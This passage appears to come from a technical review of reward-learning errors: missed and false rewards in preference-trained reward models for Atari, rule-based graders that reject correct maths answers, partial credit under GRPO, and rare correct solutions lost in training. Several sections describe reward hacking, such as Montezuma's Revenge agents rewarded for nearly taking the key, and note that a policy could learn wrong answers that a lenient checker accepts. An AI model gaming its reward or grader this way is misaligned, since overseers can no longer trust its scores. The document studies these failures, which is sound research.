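Ibarz and colleagues held back about 37% of their comparisons to check for overfitting. Holding back the same share of 10,000 comparisons would raise the chance that the training portion contains no example of the rare reward from 37% to 53%.

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are rarer still. Random play earns one about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The largest set of comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used, 6,800 pairs, covers 340,000 steps. If all the clips came from random play, there would be about an even chance that none of them showed a reward.

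The formula gives too optimistic a result when many comparisons come from the same few episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) samples 100,000 comparisons from 500 recorded episodes, so each episode appears in about 400 comparisons on average. If an event occurs in one episode in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 contains it. In that case, drawing more comparisons from the same recordings cannot add the event to the data.

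### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues found an early example of a partly learned reward in Pong. In one experiment, they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels were synthetic, so human mistakes did not cause this behaviour. When they collected comparisons throughout training, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the real score.

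Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy visits different situations as it learns, so a predictor trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few scored ones. Suppose the model learned to predict −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else. A safe volley would then earn 0 for as long as it lasted. Scoring would also earn 0, but it would start a new rally that the agent might lose. Because the model missed the reward for scoring, the best policy under its predictions would be to keep the volley going.

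DeepMind (2017) explains the volleys differently in its blog post about the same work, and by its account they would come from a false reward. According to the post, the predictor had to estimate rewards for situations without feedback and overestimated some of them, so hitting the ball back and forth seemed better than winning or losing the point.

The predicted rewards during a volley could distinguish the two accounts. If the model had only missed the reward for scoring, it would predict about the same reward for volley steps as for other uneventful steps, such as waiting for a serve, whereas a model that had learned a false reward for volleying would predict a higher one. Christiano and colleagues do not report these predictions. The missed reward is the simpler explanation, because that error alone is enough to produce an agent that defends and never scores, but the model may have made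 both errors.

Fresh comparisons would correct either error, so their success does not show which one occurred. Once the agent can return most balls, some of its returns will get past the opponent by luck. If the clips come from its current play, a few will show a scored point, the annotator will prefer them, and the predicted reward for scoring will rise. The agent will then score more often, which will produce more clips of scored points. The comparisons will also include clips of volleys, so the annotator can correct a predicted reward for volleys that is too high.

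Christiano and colleagues also kept only the latest 3,000 labels in the Atari games, so that new labels would carry enough weight. This is a drawback when events are rare, because the only informative comparison may come early in training and eventually drop out of the data.

New comparisons can't help a reward model learn about a reward that the current policy never reaches. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations showed the agent how to reach the rewards, and automatically labeling an expert's clips as better than the agent's own helped further.

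Selecting comparisons by how much predictors disagree may still miss rare rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and selected those on which the predictors disagreed most. For 5,500 labels, that means about 55,000 candidates, which would almost certainly include an event that appears in one pair in 10,000. But predictors that have never seen the event may all give it little weight, so its presence would not make a pair more likely to be selected. This method reduced performance on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random.

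### Reaching for the key without taking it

To test what happens when feedback stops, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run in each of nine games and trained a new agent from scratch on its predictions. The new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model kept updating during training, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted return rose while the real score collapsed, as would be expected if the policy were exploiting false rewards.

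The paper calls these errors loopholes and illustrates them with videos. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue of agents that meet an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose, describes the videos. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model rewards the agent too early, for an action that seems to lead to grabbing the key but doesn't. In Hero, it rewards shots that narrowly miss a spider, and in Private Eye, it rewards actions that seem to lead to capturing a suspect.

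The descriptions suggest that the reward model mistakenly rewarded the agent for almost taking the key, so the agent approached the key and left it there. This behavior can look as if the reward model had missed the reward for taking the key.

The comparisons allow this error because they constrain the total reward in a clip far more tightly than its timing. If the model places the key's reward three steps too early, 28 different 25-step clips contain the true step, the early step or both. In 22 of them, both steps appear, so the predicted total is the same as if the timing were right. Only the other 6, about a fifth, can expose the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and real rewards matched less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they attributed the loopholes to games in which an agent can exploit imprecise timing.

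An early reward does no harm as long as the agent goes on to take the key. But a new agent can collect the early reward and then do something else, as in the Crafter pickaxe example. Comparing whole clips avoids the heavy penalty for predicting a reward spike at the wrong time, but the model can still give a reward before the agent has earned it.

When the annotator keeps labelling new clips, near misses appear in the comparisons as soon as they become common, and the annotator can rate them lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily when the reward model and policy were trained together.

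### Rewards that preferences undervalue

Ibarz and colleagues' clearest example of a missed reward comes from Seaquest, in which the player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface with them. The agents did not learn to surface. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the comparisons failed to convey that collecting all the divers and surfacing is worth much more than shooting enemies. The undervalued reward was only part of the cause. The researchers had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting made up for that penalty.

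A preference label shows which clip is better, but not by how much. The label is the same whether a clip with a reward of 10 is compared with one of 11 or one of 100. To learn the difference, the model needs clips with rewards in between, which can be hard to find when clips are short. If a clip has room for at most three kills, the comparisons can show that a rescue is worth more than three kills, but not that it is worth thirty. The model can then greatly underestimate a large reward even when it appears often in the data.

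The agent trained on the learned reward finished with a Seaquest score of about 500, while an agent trained with the same algorithm and demonstrations but on the real game score reached 12,400. The second agent received a true reward at every step, so the gap reflects much more than the reward model's failure to value the divers.

Sparse rewards also make a poor reward model look well trained. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs are ties because neither clip contains a reward. Ibarz and colleagues judged the fit by comparing the model's loss with the lowest loss possible given the ties, and the two were close in both games. But if 99% of pairs are ties, a model that always predicts a tie has an average loss of 0.693, only 1% above the minimum of 0.686, even though it misses every reward. Their plots of predicted against real reward are better evidence, and they show that the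 model trained on synthetic labels captured the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge reasonably well.

It did not with human labels. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and this game was unusually sensitive to such errors. They also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Part of the problem was therefore that the contractors were teaching a different objective from the game's score.

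### Rare preferences in research from 2025 and 2026

Engineers now also use preference-trained reward models to train language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. There is still little direct evidence about rare cases. The closest is *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025), which divides the situations a reward model judges into a common "head" and a rare "tail". It argues that the parts of the network responsible for the tail get little training signal, so their predictions are overconfident and inconsistent, and a policy could exploit them. This claim is a premise of the paper's proposed framework, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. It also predicts false rewards, although the same shortage of examples could just as well cause a model to undervalue a real reward.

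Other recent work focuses more on misleading attributes than on rare ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) studies reward models that predict people's choices using shortcuts such as sycophancy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features.

More comparisons may not be enough if people do not choose as the formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) fitted reward functions to human choices on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The fitted reward function often failed to produce near-optimal behaviour on two of the paper's datasets, including one collected from people whom the researchers had trained to choose that way.

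Later work gives stronger support for collecting fresh data. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models after an early phase of training while the policy kept learning. This was enough when the early data captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking and collapse in a task called Absent Supervisor, where the early data missed it. Those models learned from observed rewards, so the problem with freezing is not limited to models trained on preferences. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and recommends collecting preference data repeatedly as the policy changes.

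## Rejected correct answers and partial credit in language-model training

Engineers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises. The program scores each answer by itself, usually 1 for correct and 0 for anything else, so nobody has to compare two answers. The program can still reject correct answers, and even when every score is right, a policy can settle on mediocre answers and hardly ever produce the best one.

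A common training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each problem, the language model, which is the policy here, writes several answers, often eight. A grader scores each of them. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The size of the push depends on the answer's *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},$$

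where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ in a group of $n$. Each answer gets a single reward once it is complete, and the method uses no critic and no imagined rollouts.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The table shows how the advantages change when the grader wrongly rejects one or both of the correct answers.

| Grader's decision | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Each wrong answer |
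|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rejects the second | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a problem and two are correct. If the grader rejects one of the correct answers, training makes that answer less likely, as if it were wrong. If the grader rejects both, all eight scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

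### Correct answers marked wrong

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often Prime Verifier, a widely used grader, rejects correct answers. Its fixed rules compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer and allow for some differences in notation. Because no part of it is learned, its mistakes are errors in the reward function, not in a reward model.

Xu and colleagues had a language model with 7 billion parameters write four answers to each of more than 250,000 maths problems. About 226,000 answers had the required format but failed the check. Two other language models reviewed these rejections, and the researchers counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models judged the answer correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were mistaken.

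This figure is a share of the model's rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers. The 87,000 cases make up less than 9% of the roughly one million answers. A manual check of 200 of these cases found only one wrong answer. The check did not cover correct answers that the two reviewers had failed to recognise, so the true share could be higher.

Most of the mistakes involved ordinary words in the answer or the reference. One problem asks whether a slow clock or a stopped clock is right more often, and the rules rejected "stopped" because the reference answer was a full sentence. Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause, such as an answer of $k < -5$ where the reference gives an interval. A few of the paper's cases are debatable. For example, a strict teacher might also reject 85.71 when the reference is 600/7.

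Xu and colleagues then measured these errors during training. They trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight answers per problem, and had language models re-mark every answer. On average, about 20% of the answers were correct but rejected. Early in training, half of the groups of eight answers contained no correct answer according to the rules, compared with 35% according to the re-marking. So in about 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. Credit matters most in these groups because the policy has only begun to solve those problems.

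A theorem in the same paper concerns the speed of learning. It measures the change in the policy at each step by

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy after step $k$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. According to the theorem, $D_k$ is larger at every step with correct rewards than with rewards that leave out some correct answers. It assumes that correct rewards increase the success rate at every step, but never double it.

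The training results are better evidence than the theorem, because a larger change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement. The proof also appears to assume that the gap in success rate between the two policies stays the same from one step to the next, but the gap would grow if the policies started out identical and learned at different speeds.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, also called TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. It increased training compute by 6%. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with the rules alone and with the recheck added.

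| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with recheck | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The large gains are on HardVerify-Math, which the researchers assembled from problems whose answers the rules tend to grade incorrectly. They also chose training problems on which the rules had rejected correct answers. The results therefore show that the recheck helps where mistaken rejections are common, but they provide little evidence about training on problems with plain numerical answers.

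On the other three tests, the differences are small and in both directions. The researchers marked those tests with the rules, so the results may understate the benefit of the recheck. Training with the recheck does less to push a policy toward the answer format the rules accept, so the rules may reject some of its correct answers during testing too.

The recheck can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so a mistaken change rewards a wrong answer. A policy could then learn to write wrong answers that the small model accepts.

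### Training a grader when most labels are "correct"

Comparing an answer with a reference is rarely enough for everyday questions, so engineers train a grader instead. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that judges answers to search-engine queries sentence by sentence. It first assesses whether a sentence agrees with the supporting documents, then reasons about whether the sentence is true.

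People labelled 93,322 sentences for this work, and 86.86% of the labels were "correct". A grader that called every sentence correct would be right about 87% of the time but would never find an error. Ordinary steps also far outnumbered bonuses in the desk example, but here the rare cases are mistakes, so a grader that misses them gives false rewards.

Ma and colleagues first trained the grader on the labels and then improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct judgement. To counter the imbalance, they added an extra reward for spotting an error and a penalty for missing one.

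An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the grader estimates a 30% chance that a sentence is wrong. If every right judgement earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, calling the sentence correct has an expected reward of 0.7, and calling it wrong has an expected reward of 0.3. Now suppose that spotting an error earns 2 and missing one earns $-1$, with the other rewards unchanged. Calling the sentence wrong then has an expected reward of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, and calling it correct has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The grader should now flag any sentence with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, instead of 50%.

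In the experiments, only the version with the extra reward and penalty consistently beat the grader without reinforcement learning. Its score for finding wrong sentences rose during training, while the scores of the two versions without the extra reward fell. Its final F1 score was still low, at 0.345 out of 1. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged sentences that are wrong.

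A lower threshold for flagging errors could lead the grader to reject more correct sentences, but there was little sign of this, since its F1 score for correct sentences was 0.924 both before and after reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much the extra reward helps a policy, because the policy results measure the benefit of the whole grader. Training on this grader alone raised the number of fully correct answers from 48 to 50 out of 94 difficult queries, and from 66 to 84 out of 100 on an easier dataset.

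### How a mediocre answer crowds out the best one

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck even when the scores are correct. Their theory applies to both fixed rules and learned reward models because it depends only on the rewards that answers receive.

The policy in their analysis gives each possible answer $y$ a number called a *logit*, $z_y$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

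$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

The logit is a weighted sum of the answer's *features*, which are numbers that describe it, and training adjusts the weights. In the simplest case the features are *orthonormal*. Each answer's feature vector then has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so training on one answer doesn't directly move another answer's logit. The update rule is

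$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y), \qquad A(y) = r(y) - V,$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward. The advantage here is the reward minus that average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An answer's logit therefore grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage, and an excellent answer that the policy hardly ever gives will gain very slowly.

Suppose a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, and the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001. All other answers earn 0. The average reward is then $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.151$.

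| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth rate of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.349 | 0.1047 |
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | 0.849 | 0.00085 |

The mediocre answer's logit grows about 120 times faster than the best answer's, even though its advantage is less than half as large. If the remaining 70% of the probability is spread thinly over many bad answers, the best answer becomes less likely even though its logit rises, because the mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster. By the time the mediocre answer reaches 99% probability, the best answer's probability has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 70,000, and its logit is growing less than a hundredth as fast as at the start.

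Shang and colleagues compare training on the true rewards with training on rewards that are identical except that the mediocre answer gets the lowest one. Let $\pi_0$ be the best answer's starting probability. The time needed to get close to the best possible reward grows at least as fast as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ with the true rewards, but no faster than $\pi_0^{-1}$ with the altered ones, so the difference becomes arbitrarily large as $\pi_0$ approaches zero. A grader that misses a reward can therefore speed up training if the reward it misses is for a mediocre answer.

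Making the best answer a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only about three. This ratio is a lower bound, so the actual delay can be longer. In simulations with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer, and it stayed there longer when the best answer started out rarer.

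The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers a single prompt and a linear softmax policy rather than a neural network, and it assumes training uses exact gradients, which are computed over every possible answer rather than a sample. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it also requires the mediocre answer to start with at least about 95% of the probability and the best answer with less than about 8 in a million. The example above shows the same mechanism but does not meet these conditions.

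Withholding the mediocre answer's reward helps only if training continues for long enough. In the example, the best answer then needs more than 900 units of training time to reach a probability of 50%, while the mediocre answer, if rewarded, reaches 99% in about 220. A training run that stopped after about 220 units would do better with the true rewards, because it would already be earning about 0.5 per answer.

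If the answers are similar enough that training on the mediocre one also raises the best one's logit, the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one. Shang and colleagues show that when the two answers are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre answer's reward to reach the best answer at all. When the answers' features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer than in the orthonormal case, and the policy may never reach the best answer.

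### Partial credit in practice

Many tasks have several requirements, and engineers have to decide whether to reward an answer that meets only some of them. Shang and colleagues tested both options with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and used a fixed rule to check whether the response followed each one. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

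When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy at first, both rewards tended to work well.

One reason partial credit can hold a policy back is that random sampling rarely produces the best answer. With the probabilities from the earlier example and groups of eight, about 93% of groups contain both mediocre and bad answers but no best answer. Under partial credit, each of these groups pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every answer in such a group scores 0, so the policy doesn't change until a group includes the best answer, which happens in about one group in 125.

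Waiting for a fully correct answer becomes impractical if the policy almost never gives one. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. They also found that, under partial credit, the model quickly learned pairs of instructions with very different starting probabilities, including pairs it failed to learn under the all-or-nothing reward. Starting probabilities alone are therefore not enough to choose a reward.

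Whether partial credit is an error depends on what the designers want. If they place some value on a half-correct answer, a reward of 0.5 is accurate and withholding it is a missed reward. If they value only fully correct answers, the same 0.5 is a false reward. The policy gets stuck in the same way in both cases, because training uses only the rewards the policy receives.

### Wrong rewards that do little harm

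Shang and colleagues also identify two kinds of error that usually make little difference. One is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average reward at the start of training. If the average is 0.151, an answer that deserves 0.1 but gets 0 has a negative advantage either way, so it generally won't become more likely. They make an exception for the answer with the highest true reward, because a reward below the average removes the advantage that would have made that answer more likely.

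The other kind is a wrong reward for an answer that the policy is very unlikely to give. Suppose one policy trains on the true rewards and another on rewards that are wrong only for a set of answers $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta$. Up to training time $T$, the two policies' probabilities for any group of answers differ by no more than $\epsilon$ as long as

$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

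where $\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the initial probability of giving one of the affected answers and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the affected answers may have a combined probability of about 1 in a million at $T = 1$, but only about 1 in 24 billion at $T = 2$.

This result also applies to the best answer if it is rare enough, so for a limited time, a policy that gets the correct reward for that answer behaves almost the same as one that gets no reward for it. The earlier example is too extreme for the formula to guarantee this, but direct calculation shows the same behavior. By the time the mediocre answer reaches 99% probability, the correct reward has made the best answer only about 1.4% more likely than it would have been if its logit had not moved. A stall like the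 robot's is therefore not enough to show that a reward is missing, because correct rewards can also produce one.

Giving the best answer a reward of 0 may change almost nothing in a short training run, but it can rule out that answer in a longer one. With the correct reward, the best answer still has the highest advantage, so the policy can eventually move to it. If the grader gives the best answer 0, the mediocre answer has the highest available reward, and further training only reinforces it.

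To see whether the theory helps with real models, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 learned reward models. The usual accuracy measure counts it as an error whenever a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Their version ignores the error if the worse answer's predicted reward is below the policy's average. This version was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce good policies, but its correlation with the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

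### Correct answers that the policy never samples

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to rare correct answers when training samples only a few answers per problem, since a grader can't reward an answer that was never sampled. The graders check answers automatically and give one of two scores, and the analysis assumes they make no mistakes.

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability $\mu$ and gives a particular rare kind of correct answer with probability $\tau$. A group of $N$ answers changes the policy only if it contains both correct and wrong answers. The probability that it does so without including the rare kind is

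$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two remove the groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the formula gives these values:

| Group size | Chance that training changes the policy but misses the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |
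| 512 | 0.6% |

Very small groups often contain only correct or only wrong answers, in which case they don't change the policy. Very large groups usually include the rare answer. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, and eight is a common choice because each extra answer takes computing time.

Missing the rare answer does more than delay its reward. In a simplified model of the update, an answer $i$ that is absent from the group has its logit changed by

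$$\Delta z_i = -\frac{\eta}{N}\, S_R\, p_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i$ the answer's probability and $S_R$ the reward-weighted probability of the answers in the group. If wrong answers score 0, $S_R$ is positive whenever the group contains a correct answer. The logit of an absent answer then falls, whether that answer is right or wrong. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, however, it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers, while most of the others lost probability.

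F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group of $N$ answers by $(1 - X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of correct answers. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps 35% of its usual influence, and a group with one keeps 94%. The policy therefore changes less on problems it already solves, which gives common solutions less opportunity to displace rare ones.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average results on maths tests. A problem counts as solved in 256 tries if at least one of the 256 answers is correct, so this measure tests whether the policy can still produce solutions it rarely gives.

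| Training | Group size | Solved in one try (%) | Solved in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled the share of problems the model solved in one try, but the model then solved fewer problems in 256 tries than it had before training. F-GRPO brought the 256-try figure back to about its original level. The dip at intermediate group sizes fits the formula, although Plyusov and colleagues caution that their analysis cannot predict where the dip will occur in a real language model.

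Much of the improvement on these tests may come from changing the policy less. Lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average scaling raised the 256-try figure by 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO. On tests outside mathematics, the lower learning rate gained only 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for F-GRPO, so the choice of which groups to scale down seems to matter more there.

A more direct measurement tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that had been rare before training. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight reduced their likelihood more than F-GRPO did, and GRPO with groups of two reduced it least. In a maze task with exactly one correct path per maze, ordinary GRPO also lowered the chance that at least one of many tries would succeed, and the drop was smaller with F-GRPO. The loss of alternative solutions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the decline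 must occur across problems, as the policy gets better at some mazes and stops finding the path through others.

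## Missed rewards, false rewards and missed penalties compared

Three studies compare missed rewards with false ones, and all three conclude that missed rewards do less harm. This conclusion depends on the agent still having some way to find or recognise success. The failure of the robot that stopped after its first task need not contradict it, because the robot's reward model sometimes left it with no way to do either.

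### Flipping rewards at random

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) wanted to reward robots from camera images alone, so they first tested whether missed or false rewards would do more damage. They trained a robot arm to move its gripper close to a goal position, changing a share of the positive rewards to negative in one test and a share of the negative rewards to positive in another. The arm learned the task even at a very high miss rate, but its performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common.

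Lin and colleagues explain that a false reward keeps drawing the agent to the wrong place. After a missed reward, the agent can still learn from other successes, although it may learn more slowly or settle on a worse policy.

This explanation fits errors that always occur in the same place better than random ones. Suppose the correct reward is 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and errors flip the sign of each reward independently. If half the positive rewards turn negative, the average reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. If half the negative rewards turn positive, the average is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In both cases the average reward is 1 higher at the goal than elsewhere, so the best policy is the same.

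Equal rates of false and missed rewards can produce very different numbers of errors. If an untrained arm is at the goal for one step in 50, a 10% rate of false rewards produces about five false rewards for every real one, while a 10% miss rate removes only a tenth of the real ones.

The training method also kept successes plentiful through *goal relabelling*, which replaces the intended goal of a stored attempt with a position the arm actually reached. A failed attempt at one goal then becomes a successful attempt at another. The desk robot did not have this source of extra successes.

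For their image-based method, Lin and colleagues went further and gave a positive reward only when the camera image exactly matched the goal image. This rule produces no false rewards, but it misses every success in which the two images differ at all. They prove that the best policy under this rule loses little. If the quickest route to the true goal region takes $t_1$ steps, and moving between any two points in the region takes at most $d$ steps, the policy reaches the region within $t_1 + d$ steps, because it heads for the one rewarded point, which lies inside the region.

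On a real robot arm, training on exact matches diverged unless the researchers balanced positive and negative examples and discarded examples that were likely missed rewards. They attribute the failure to the large number of negative rewards, many of which were false. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

### Rewards from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can represent images and text as lists of numbers, which lets a program measure the similarity between an agent's behaviour and a written instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that receive this similarity as an extra reward. In a grid-world navigation task, an agent without the extra reward scored 24.9, while agents with two versions of it scored 12.4 and 19.4. Similarity scores were often high even when the researchers reversed the recording or added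 "do not" to the instruction.

Huang and colleagues separated the effects of missed and false rewards by replacing the learned model with a program given the correct subgoals. One version removed a percentage of the rewarding states. The other kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 for visiting certain places, which covered a percentage of the map. False rewards lowered the final score more than missed rewards did. But as in the reaching task, the percentages are hard to compare, because a map contains far more places than subgoals.

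A further test used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. All the agents used PPO, a standard training algorithm, and some also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The speed measure in the table is the area under the learning curve, so higher is better.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Speed of learning | Agents that reached the exit |
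|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and instruction rewards that also pay for near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus and instruction rewards that ignore the order of steps | 0.051 | 16.7% |

When the rewards ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept following the final one, to walk left to the door, without first collecting the key it needed.

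Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of missed rewards, since it gets no reward for following instructions. It did much better than the agents with false rewards. But the agent in the first row also gets no reward for following instructions, and it never reached the exit. Adding correct instruction rewards raised its success rate to 100%. Missing all these rewards was therefore tolerable only for the agent that had another way to find the exit.

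Their theoretical argument is less convincing than these experiments. They bound the loss in performance by a sum of two terms and say that the bound still holds when rewards are missed. In their formula, underestimating a state's value reduces one term but increases the other. They also say they have no closed-form bound for overestimates, but the lack of a bound does not show that overestimates cause a larger loss.

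### Choosing the best of several answers

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a sharper result for *best-of-N* selection. In this method, a language model writes $N$ answers to a problem, a grader accepts or rejects each one, and the program returns one of the accepted answers.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $\beta$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The chance that the grader accepts any one answer is

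$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

and the chance that the program returns an accepted answer that is correct is

$$P_N = \left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q}.$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that the grader accepts at least one answer. The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Writing more answers brings the bracketed term close to 1 but does not change the fraction.

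Suppose 10% of answers are correct and the grader accepts all of them, along with 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 10 correct and 9 wrong, so success cannot exceed 10/19, or about 53%, however many answers the model writes. If the grader instead rejects half the correct answers and all the wrong ones, the chance of having an accepted correct answer among ten falls from 65% to 40%, but it keeps rising as $N$ grows.

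| Grader's errors | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Rejects half the correct answers | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| Accepts 10% of the wrong answers | 46% | 53% | 53% |
| Rejects every correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the program picks at random when the grader rejects everything, the 40% becomes 43%, and the bottom row becomes 10%.

The theorem covers missed rewards only when $\beta$ is below 1, which excludes the bottom row. In practice, a grader may reject every correct answer to some problems and none to others. For example, the rule-based grader that rejected "stopped" in the clock problem would presumably reject that answer every time.

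Suppose the grader rejects every correct answer to half of the problems and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 50%, but success now levels off at 50%, or 55% with random picks. Missed rewards can therefore cap success almost as low as false rewards did in the example. The cap depends on how the misses are distributed across problems, so the average miss rate is not enough to predict it.

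### When a whole kind of success earns nothing

The desk robot's reward model predicted bonuses from states and tended to make similar predictions for similar states, so its misses were not random. If it missed the bonus when a block left the table, it would probably miss it again when the arm pushed the block off another time. Bonuses for the other tasks didn't solve this, because putting one block in the bin doesn't teach the arm to push a different block off the table.

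The exact-match rule also made the same mistakes every time, but it did little harm to the best policy because the arm could satisfy the true goal by aiming for the one point that still earned a reward. A consistent miss does serious damage when the remaining rewards do not lead the agent to the neglected outcome.

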